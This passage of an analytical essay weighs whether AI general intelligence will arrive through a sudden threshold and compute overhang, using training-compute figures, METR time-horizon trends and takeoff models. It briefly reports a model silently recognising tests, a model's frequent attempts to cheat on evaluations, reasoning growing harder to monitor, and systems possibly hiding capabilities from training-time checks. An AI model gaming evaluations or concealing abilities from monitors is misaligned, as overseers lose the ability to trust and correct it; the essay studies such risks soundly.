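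Other leading models used much less. The Chinese news article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and in many cases far fewer. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN noted that this figure includes reinforcement learning, and a reply pointed out that the largest Claude models may still have used more.

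Nobody knows M, but without a figure for it we can't say how much "far more than the minimum" is. One candidate is Cannell's disputed estimate for a human brain, 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations, since people are the only agreed example of general intelligence. The table uses a growth rate of 4.3-fold a year.

| Minimum for general intelligence | Overhang for GPT-6 Astra | Overhang for a run of 10²⁶ operations |
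|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 940-fold, 4.7 years | 100-fold, 3.2 years |
| 10²⁵ operations | 94-fold, 3.1 years | 10-fold, 1.6 years |
| 10²⁶ operations | 9.4-fold, 1.5 years | none |

Using Epoch AI's faster growth rate for language models, fivefold a year, would shorten the longest of these from 4.7 years to 4.3. The choice of the minimum, M, matters much more. If M is above 10²⁷, there is no overhang in computing power, and developers would have to keep scaling up even after someone found the missing piece.

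With steady growth, the overhang in years is the time since the largest run first passed M. If 10²⁴ operations are enough, developers have had the necessary computing power since about the start of 2022. If they found the missing piece in September 2026, the jump in scale would equal the difference between the largest training runs of early 2022 and those of September 2026. That difference is big, but much of the progress in those years came from better algorithms and training methods, so scale alone would have brought less.

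Better algorithms also reduce the number of years of progress that the gap represents. If they tripled the value of each operation every year, effective compute would grow about 13-fold a year. The gap would still be 940-fold, but it would equal only 2.7 years of progress at that rate.

AI Impacts also measures jumps in years of earlier progress, and the figures in the table are not extraordinary by that measure. It had verified only about five technological advances worth more than ten years of progress, and knew of several other likely cases. The largest overhang in the table is worth about five years. But the table counts years of growth in computing power, while AI Impacts counts years of progress in results, such as chess ratings, so the two measures agree only if the surplus computing power turns fully into ability.

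The size of the jump also depends on how gradually developers use the surplus. If the missing piece is a new design, they might try it at 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations before matching the largest runs. They would then see three weaker general systems first. Because they already have the machines, these steps could take much less than 4.7 years, but each would still give some warning. The whole jump would come at once only if developers first used the missing piece in one of their largest runs or added it to a finished model.

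### Whether the surplus would become ability

Ruthenis assumes that computing power and knowledge acquired for one purpose will serve another. But a general planner might not be able to use all the facts and habits a network learns from text, because the network can store a fact in a form that helps it complete a sentence but not choose an action. Ruthenis describes general intelligence as a principled way of drawing on the knowledge in a system's model of the world, so a planner that couldn't reach that knowledge wouldn't count as fully general. The definition doesn't remove the uncertainty, because developers might first produce a planner that could reach only some of the knowledge.

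Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 provide some evidence. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A lower loss roughly indicates that the model has learned more from its training text. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news summary, lists the loss of several OpenAI models alongside their scores on an index of overall capability.

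| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. They had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 and 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicted text much better than any of them but scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. So a model can have far more ability than it shows, and further training can bring out more ability than additional knowledge does, as we would expect if there were an overhang.

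The same figures are evidence against the overhang being released all at once. Capability rose from GPT-4o to o1 and again from o1 to o3, but neither step took a model from weak to far beyond human ability. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which oaoage lists with nearly equal losses, scored 130, 133 and 140. In both families, developers drew on roughly the same stock of knowledge several times and gained more capability each time. Judging how much of the overhang such training has already used up requires looking at the record of AI agents since 2024.

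The figures also don't distinguish existing abilities that reinforcement learning made usable from new ones it added. If o3 learned new skills from practice, it gained ability in the ordinary way, by using more computing power, and those skills weren't already present in GPT-4o. A test of the overhang would have to show that too little training to teach much unlocked a wide range of abilities. Baherwani and colleagues found something similar when they redirected a few attention heads, but only for elementary skills in small models.

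The effect of surplus computing power is just as uncertain. Ruthenis infers from a large surplus that the first general AI would be strongly superhuman, but nobody knows how much general intelligence a given number of training operations produces. A 940-fold surplus might produce a gap as large as the one between a child and a scientist, or it might mostly make the system faster and more reliable at the same level.

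### Catching the threshold during training

Ruthenis suggests a way to restore the period in which general AI is still weak. Researchers would build a tool that recognises the core of general intelligence inside a network, and run it throughout training. As soon as the tool detected the core forming, they would stop training, keep the weak general AI and experiment on it. Ruthenis thinks this could be part of a workable plan but sees several problems. The tool would have to be far more advanced than anything available in 2023. The transition might be so fast that researchers would have to pause training and examine the network very often, which would add to the cost. And the weak AI might still be very dangerous, as an uploaded copy of a human genius could be.

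Frequent checks need not slow training much if they are automatic. Suppose a training run has 100,000 steps and lasts 90 days, so that each step takes about 78 seconds. A transition of ten steps would take 13 minutes. A check every ten steps could catch it, and if each check took as long as a step, the run would take only 10% longer. False alarms would be a bigger problem. The run would include 10,000 checks, so a tool that raised a false alarm once in a thousand checks would stop the run needlessly about ten times.

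Developers also save copies of a network as they train it, so they might not have to catch the transition as it happens. If they noticed a jump afterwards, they could return to the last copy saved before it, repeat the training with the same data and save a copy at every step. But they would have to notice the jump before the stronger system did any harm. This would be difficult if training let the system act on real computers, or if the system hid what it could do.

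The recognition tool is still the main obstacle, and leading research teams have become less ambitious about understanding networks completely. Anthropic's team had long tried to break neural networks down into understandable parts and describe how those parts work together, but it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering (Smith and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

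Researchers have meanwhile become better at reading what a network represents at a given moment. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Leaving out something important makes the reconstruction worse, so training favours informative descriptions. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model internally represented the situation as a test without mentioning this in its written output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which picks out concepts partway through a model's computation and finds the intermediate results of its reasoning more reliably than earlier versions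 of the lens did.

These methods reveal the content of a model's reasoning, but general intelligence in Ruthenis's sense is a way of using content. A universal planner and a large collection of habits might represent the same goal, obstacle and next move. Researchers could perhaps come closer to detecting general intelligence by teaching a model an unfamiliar concept and checking whether it immediately appears in the intermediate steps of the model's plans. The concept would probably appear in some plans and not in others, and researchers would then have to decide how often it must appear to justify stopping a training run.

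Lindsey reports that Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing because models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A new way of planning would therefore be less likely to show up in text that people can read.

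Developers could also stop at a fixed level of a quantity they can already measure, without knowing what general intelligence looks like inside a network. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Such a limit could reduce the danger from an agency overhang, because models would stop gaining knowledge while they still lacked the ability to use it.

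Kaplan supports shared measures but thinks pretraining loss has drawbacks as a basis for a limit. The loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds, as comparing GPT-4o with o3 shows. According to oaoage, Anthropic also warns that developers could shift the figure by changing how they train or test, and that a limit could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. If Ruthenis is right, this push towards reinforcement learning could defeat the purpose of the limit. Reinforcement learning directly rewards reaching goals, so a general planner is more likely to form there than in pretraining, and it would form in models that already had the knowledge.

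## What happened when language models were trained as agents

In the December 2023 exchange, a commenter asked Ruthenis whether the many attempts to turn LLMs into agents would use up much of the overhang. Another reader replied that they hadn't used up any of it, because almost none of them worked, and that few people had yet put much effort into giving LLMs better memory or control over what they did next. This reader still expected a discontinuity, though perhaps a less sharp one, since agents might work partially before they worked well.

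Developers have since put a great deal of effort into building agents. The results are the closest we have to a test of Ruthenis's claim that the surplus would turn into capability within about one training run.

### How developers added agency

The first attempts to build agents from GPT-4, in 2023, didn't retrain the model. A program such as AutoGPT gave GPT-4 a goal, carried out the action it proposed, added the result to the text and prompted it for the next action. GPT-4 hadn't been trained for long jobs, and it tended to repeat itself or lose track of the goal. Improving the software around the model helped somewhat. In 2024 a Princeton team built SWE-agent, which gave GPT-4 simple commands for searching, editing and running code. It fixed 12.5% of a set of real software faults, compared with about 4% for the best earlier system that had to answer in one go. So some ability was available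 without retraining, but not much.

Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, changed how language models were trained. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and reinforcement learning rewards chains that end in a correct answer, mostly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The models learned to split up problems, notice their own mistakes and start again, which agents also need to do. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a scale that combines nearly 40 tests and gives a model more credit for doing well on the hard ones. Before reasoning models, the top score on this scale had been rising by about 6 points a year. In Epoch AI's figures from September 2026, o1-mini scored 6.6 points above the best earlier model, and three months later o1 scored another 6.0 points above o1-mini.

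In 2025 developers began using the loop in training, as Wiblin explains in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* They applied reinforcement learning to whole coding jobs, using a program to check the result and giving credit for partial progress. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had just introduced a measure for such agents in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would take. The best model of February 2025 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November, had one of about five hours.

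Programmers changed their minds even faster. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer, dismissed AI agents as slop, and two months later he compared them to a powerful alien tool. Wiblin's explanation is that the chance of a mistake at each step had fallen far enough to make delegation worthwhile. Suppose every step carries the same small chance of ruining the job:

| Chance of ruining the job at each step | Length of job finished half the time | Chance of finishing a 100-step job |
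|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 steps | 13% |
| 1% | 69 steps | 37% |
| 0.5% | 138 steps | 61% |

Halving the error rate doubles the time horizon. For someone delegating 100-step jobs, two halvings turn an agent from a nuisance into a useful assistant. Wiblin also points out that, as far as he could tell, nobody had made progress on the abilities critics had called missing, such as learning continually from experience. More training of the same kind seems to have been enough to produce the improvement.

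By early 2026 people were running teams of agents, in which some divided up a project and others did the parts. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, used reinforcement learning to train its Kimi K2.5 model to direct up to 100 helpers, and reported that the team finished some jobs up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. That is a gain in speed, and there is no standard measure of how much a team can do that a single agent can't. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published on the blog Planned Obsolescence in March 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR mentions agents that had written a web browser and a compiler from precise specifications. Either job would take a person weeks or months.

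Cotra explains that teams might matter so much because longer projects are easier to divide. People can't usefully split up the debugging of a single failed test, because each action depends on everything before it. A month-long project divides more easily, and people nearly always divide a project that takes years. If agents could reliably do 80-hour jobs, they might therefore keep making progress on a project of any size. Cotra doubts this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But if it did work, time horizons would rise abruptly because long jobs can be broken into shorter ones, without any new kind of reasoning inside the models.

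METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) directly compared two models on a single research task. People had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, released in June. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight. That is a large gain for four months, but the study was a small pilot.

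### How METR measures time horizons

METR introduced the measure because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps. This nearly describes an agency overhang, although the researchers weren't arguing for one. The best models of early 2025 almost always completed tasks that took people less than four minutes, but completed fewer than a tenth of those that took more than about four hours.

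METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the remaining tasks it relies on estimates. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length:

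chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which makes b about 0.8. The curve predicts GPT-5 would succeed at about 27% of eight-hour tasks. Extended to shorter tasks, it gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute, though METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

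A 50% horizon describes an agent's average success across tasks of that length, and its success can vary widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. METR's times come from people who are new to the code, so someone who already knew it might need far less time.

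### How fast the horizon has grown

Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days so far in 2025. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that greatly scaling up reinforcement learning could make progress much faster, perhaps reaching an eight-hour horizon by that August. Developers did scale it up, but GPT-5 reached little more than two hours, and Greenblatt saw no very large jumps along the way.

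METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) added longer tasks and found a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole period, but 130.8 days since 2023. The newest estimate comes from a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

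| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026, all models | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| November 2026, newest trend | about 3.6 months | about 10-fold |

Some of this acceleration depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's older task set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, about a month longer than with the newer set.

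The estimates for single models became much less certain as METR ran out of hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but the plausible range is about 5 to 66 hours. Understanding AI reports that METR's David Rein insisted the estimate was literally "extremely noisy". An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks took people that long. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours with this task set are unreliable. Small choices in the analysis also matter more near the limit. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. METR (2026) also found that GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended heavily on how METR counted the model's frequent attempts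 to cheat.

The trend in METR's time horizons has held up better than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. Every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the growth would look slower.

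### Whether progress sped up, and by how much at once

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: Epoch's own index, METR's horizons, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, ranging from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. They compared the curves by fitting each one to the earlier data and checking how well it predicted later results, and they repeated the test as they added more data.

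On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and climbs two to three times as steeply. By September 2026 the slopes on Epoch AI's index were 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. Several other upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so the shape of the acceleration is uncertain. Its date is uncertain too, since an earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put the break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out.

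The steeper slope is some evidence against a sudden release. If developers had released a fixed stock of ability all at once, the line would have jumped and then continued at its old slope. A lasting change of slope suggests that they released the stock gradually or found an additional source of progress.

For a more direct comparison, the table shows the largest gains by single releases over the previous best model in Epoch AI's data, which run to August 2026.

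| Model | Release | Gain in points | Years of progress at the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

The largest jump equaled about a year of earlier progress. Since o1-mini and o1 came from the same new method, we could count them as one jump of about two years. This combined jump is the best candidate for a capability discontinuity since 2023, but it left the models well short of human experts at most long tasks. Later jumps were smaller, even though developers were spending far more on reinforcement learning by then.

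METR's scale shows a similar pattern. The rise from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 took two and a half months, but would have taken about eight months at the average pace since 2019.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no scale of AI capability has equal steps, so comparisons like these need some caution. Six points in late 2024 might represent more real improvement than six points in 2023, or less. Converting points into years of earlier progress helps only if the amount of improvement each point represents didn't change around the time of the jump.

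Progress has also sped up more recently, though agency training may not be the direct cause. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the results of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research is probably the main reason. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

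Epoch AI's public data are consistent with the estimate. The best score of any Anthropic model rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until June 2026. However, Anthropic began the faster period about three points behind OpenAI, so some of its progress was catching up. The top score across all companies stayed close to its linear trend.

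### Forecasts that proved too low

In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. The old trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised the estimate to account for the recent acceleration. Within weeks Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. METR expected 19 of the software tasks in its set to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In March Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

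If the best models now have a horizon of about one working week, or 40 hours, then Cotra's original January forecast of 24 hours was too low, and the March forecast is so far too high. Forty hours is less than one doubling above 24, so progress ran about three months ahead of the January forecast. A capability discontinuity of the kind Ruthenis predicts would have produced a much larger error. Forecasters have also overestimated progress, as the hopes for an eight-hour horizon in August 2025 show.

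Cotra scored ten other predictions in an August 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence and concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of expectations, with AI systems finding proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. Claude Fable 5 finished a long Pokémon game in about 50 hours with only general-purpose software around it, which Cotra had expected AI to be able to do by the end of the year. But Cotra knew of no AI that had organised a wedding for 100 guests, and thought AI was still far from being able to. This takes judgement and reliability over many weeks, and no program can check the result.

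### Did the surplus come out, or has it grown?

The simplest account of these three years is that developers put the surplus to use gradually. LLMs already had much of the knowledge they needed, and reinforcement learning taught them to use it on longer and longer tasks. Progress sped up but remained continuous. This is roughly what the commenter suggested in 2023, except that retraining the models achieved far more than wrapping them in loops.

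Someone who shares Ruthenis's view of LLMs can give a different account. In 2023 Ruthenis thought LLMs filled in very abstract templates. Reinforcement learning might only have added templates for pursuing goals in areas where a program can check success. Today's agents would then be imitating agency without having the missing ability. The resources this ability could use have meanwhile grown. By the estimates given earlier, the largest training run is now nearly a hundred times the size of GPT-4's, so the eventual jump would be larger than Ruthenis expected in 2023.

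The evidence for imitation comes mostly from work that is hard to check. WeirdML, which gives models few attempts and no tools, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two models that lead Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

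But METR has found similar exponential growth in other areas, from different starting points, which suggests that developers are releasing the same surplus at different times in different kinds of work. The Pokémon result is also evidence against pure imitation, because the model had to keep pursuing its goals for many hours in a game that its developers hadn't specially trained it to play. It had probably read a lot about Pokémon, though, so this isn't a test in a truly new domain.

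The imitation account also creates a problem for Ruthenis's argument, which treats general intelligence and agency as the same ability. If a system can do a week of skilled work without general intelligence, then much useful agency doesn't depend on crossing the threshold. Crossing it later wouldn't add abilities that agents already have. The jump could still be large, but it would have to come from work that agents still do badly, such as choosing research directions or dealing with people.

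The two accounts lead to different expectations. If the surplus is coming out gradually, judgement should improve along a curve like coding's, months or years behind it, and few models should gain more than a year's worth of progress at once. Growth should also slow at some point, because developers could expand reinforcement learning very quickly only while it used a small share of their computing power. Once it uses a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total. A doubling time of 3.6 months shows no sign of that slowdown yet, although AI's contribution to research could be hiding it.

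If today's agents are imitating agency, progress should stay concentrated in work that programs can check, and the gap between agents' coding and their judgement should persist or widen. Later, a new method should improve many neglected kinds of work at once, including kinds that nobody had built training for. No method has done this since 2023. Reasoning models came closest, but Epoch AI warns that the acceleration they brought may be mostly limited to programming and mathematics.

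So far, the evidence supports gradual release. The imitation account correctly predicts where agents are weakest, but developers also trained agents hardest on work that programs can check, which predicts the same weaknesses. The accounts differ most clearly on whether the weak areas will catch up one at a time or all together. METR can test this by giving its judgement tasks to successive models, as long as developers don't start training on similar tasks.

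## Takeoff speed with and without a threshold and an overhang

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom summed up takeoff speed in one relation:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving an AI system, whether it comes from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is resistance to improvement, or how much effort each further gain takes. Bostrom called the point at which the system starts doing most of this work the crossover. After the crossover, optimisation power rises with the system's own ability, so the speed depends mainly on what happens to recalcitrance. Suppose that ability first doubles in 12 months:

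| Recalcitrance, each time ability doubles | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| Stays the same | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Halves | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |

In these terms, a threshold is a point where recalcitrance suddenly drops, so that slightly more work achieves a lot after years of work achieved little. An overhang keeps recalcitrance low for some distance beyond that point, because the resources for further gains already exist. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might fall once a system could learn from the mass of existing human text. LLMs have since learned from much of that text, but takeoff hasn't been sudden so far.

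Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. His formula, in which the rate of improvement equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance, doesn't support this by itself, since any history of progress fits it if we choose the right recalcitrance.

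Hanson objected on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that Bostrom gave no reason why one project should improve so much faster than the rest of the world. He compared such a project to a single blacksmith in the year 1000 forging an industry. In Hanson's view, "intelligence" is just a name for doing many mental tasks well using thousands of good parts, so there is no single place to improve it. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another.

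A binary threshold would answer Hanson's argument, because finding the missing piece would give a project more than thousands of small improvements could. His experience of AI also ended in the 1990s, long before the transformer made a large difference. But the transformer's inventors published their design and rivals soon adopted it, so it didn't let one project outpace the world. Takeoff could still be fast without a single leader if many projects sped up together.

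### Width, distance and overhang

A simple model can separate the effects of a threshold and an overhang. Let effective compute grow by g orders of magnitude a year. If, as in the earlier example, training computation grows 4.3-fold a year and better algorithms triple the value of each operation every year, g is about 1.1, close to the value of 1 used below. If ability goes from marginal to fully general while effective compute grows by w orders of magnitude, the transition takes w/g years.

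| Width (w) | Growth in effective compute | Time, if g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000-fold | 4 years |
| 1 | 10-fold | 1 year |
| 0.1 | 26% | about 5 weeks |

Premise 1 of Ruthenis's argument amounts to the claim that w is close to zero. A company that released a model every three months would release about 16 during a four-year passage, each slightly more general than the last. With a five-week passage, one model would lack general intelligence and the next would probably have it.

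The width says nothing about how capable the first general system is. For that we need two more quantities. Let d be the distance, in orders of magnitude of effective compute, from the first fully general system to one far beyond human ability. Let h be the size of the overhang in the same units. The length of the whole takeoff is then

T = w/g + (d − h)/g

where the second term is zero if the overhang is at least as large as the distance. Nobody knows d. The next table sets it at 3 for illustration, and sets the overhang at either zero or 3, which is close to the largest earlier estimate, 940-fold.

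| Case | w | h | To general intelligence | From there to far beyond human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 0 | 4 years | 3 years | 7 years |
| Threshold only | 0.1 | 0 | 5 weeks | 3 years | 3.1 years |
| Overhang only | 4 | 3 | 4 years | no further time | 4 years |
| Both | 0.1 | 3 | 5 weeks | no further time | 5 weeks |

With neither a threshold nor an overhang, progress is gradual throughout. With only a threshold, the way the system works changes within weeks, but the first general AI is weak and improves on trend for three years. This would be a mechanistic discontinuity without much of a capability discontinuity. AI Impacts thinks that new technologies generally begin like this, because they rarely start high on any measure that matters. The first aeroplane was 40 feet wide, but it didn't fly far or fast.

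With only an overhang, the system can use more of the surplus as it becomes more general. It makes seven years' worth of progress in four, which is fast but continuous. The record of AI agents since 2024 looks most like this case. Only a threshold and an overhang together produce a jump that could happen within a training run.

Even together, a threshold and an overhang don't produce a sharp takeoff if the overhang is too small. If a minimal general intelligence takes 10²⁵ operations to train, the overhang for GPT-6 Astra is 94-fold, or about two orders of magnitude. Takeoff would then last a little over a year, even with a very narrow threshold. If the distance were six orders of magnitude instead of three, a 940-fold overhang would still leave three years of ordinary growth. Ruthenis therefore has to show that the overhang is large compared with the distance, which nobody has measured.

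The model assumes that general intelligence arrives with more effective compute, but a new design might supply it as soon as someone has the right idea. In that case, w/g wouldn't measure the wait, and the shortest possible takeoff would depend on how long the new system takes to train. The model also gives every skill the same width. If coding, planning and social judgement become general at different times, the overall passage is wider than the passage for any one skill. Finally, the model assumes that all of the surplus turns into ability, which is doubtful.

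But the most important simplification is that g stays constant. AI already helps with AI research, and the more it helps, the faster effective compute can grow.

### How feedback alone could make takeoff fast

In the slowest of the four cases, AI has to cross seven orders of magnitude with no threshold and no overhang. We assume that g starts at 1 and rises by a fixed percentage for each order of magnitude gained.

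| Rise in g per order of magnitude | Time to gain seven |
|---|---|
| None | 7 years |
| 20% | 4.0 years |
| 50% | 2.3 years |
| 100% | 1.4 years |

In the last row, the first order of magnitude takes almost nine months, while the last three together take about four weeks. So the final stretch is as fast as Ruthenis's jump, even though progress is continuous. But anyone measuring the pace of progress would have warning, because they would see it increase for well over a year before those last four weeks, whereas with a threshold and an overhang the earlier trend could look ordinary.

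The time between rounds of improvement matters as much as the size of each round. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* illustrates this with Fermi's reactor. About 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed, and without them each fission would have caused slightly less than one more. The reaction's growth therefore depended on the delayed neutrons, and it took two minutes to double. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached the same multiplication factor of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

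Yudkowsky applied this to AI. An AI that improves its own software or buys time on existing computers can reinvest its gains faster than one that has to wait for new chip factories, even if the gains are equally large. He also described an "intelligence fizzle", in which each further gain takes exponentially more effort and the process soon levels off. Which of these happens depends on the returns to research, which several people have tried to estimate.

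### Three published models

In his compute-centric model, published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defines takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. Davidson calls the extra effective compute this requires the effective FLOP gap (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). His best guess for the gap is four orders of magnitude, which corresponds to w = 4 in the small model.

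At a constant tenfold growth a year, crossing the gap would take four years. Davidson's median is three, because investment rises and AI does more and more of the research. Effective compute therefore grows about 22-fold a year on average during takeoff. The model divides research on software and hardware into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute increases. Research then improves software according to a rule that economists use for technological progress in general:

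growth rate of software efficiency = research effort / (software efficiency)^β

This is Bostrom's relation with a specific formula for recalcitrance. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software efficiency halves the growth that a given amount of effort produces.

Davidson's model has no threshold, because its gap of four orders of magnitude spreads automation over a wide range. It also has no stock of knowledge that stays unused until AI gains a missing ability. Davidson assumed both of these things, so the three-year result isn't evidence against Ruthenis. Someone who believed in a binary threshold could set the gap close to zero and get a much shorter takeoff from the same equations.

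In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought model what happens after AI can do all the research on AI software, assuming the number of chips stays fixed. Better software then increases research effort, because the same chips can run more or better AI researchers. The model uses a quantity r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the last if r is greater than 1, and more time if r is less than 1. In the simplest version, where doubling software efficiency also doubles research effort, r equals 1/β, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

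| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 25 months |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 months |

Ten doublings are about three orders of magnitude, the same distance as in the four cases. Davidson and Houlden used a central value of about 1.2 for r at the start, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and assumed it would fall as software approached its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would be compressed into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would be.

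The condition that r exceeds 1 is a kind of threshold, but it concerns research, not whether a system can plan with new concepts. Crossing it doesn't cause a jump, because moving r from just below 1 to just above it only slightly changes the time that ten doublings take. The explosion also doesn't need an overhang in Ruthenis's sense. It does need room for large software improvements on existing chips. Someone could call that a surplus, but researchers have to discover the improvements before anyone can use them.

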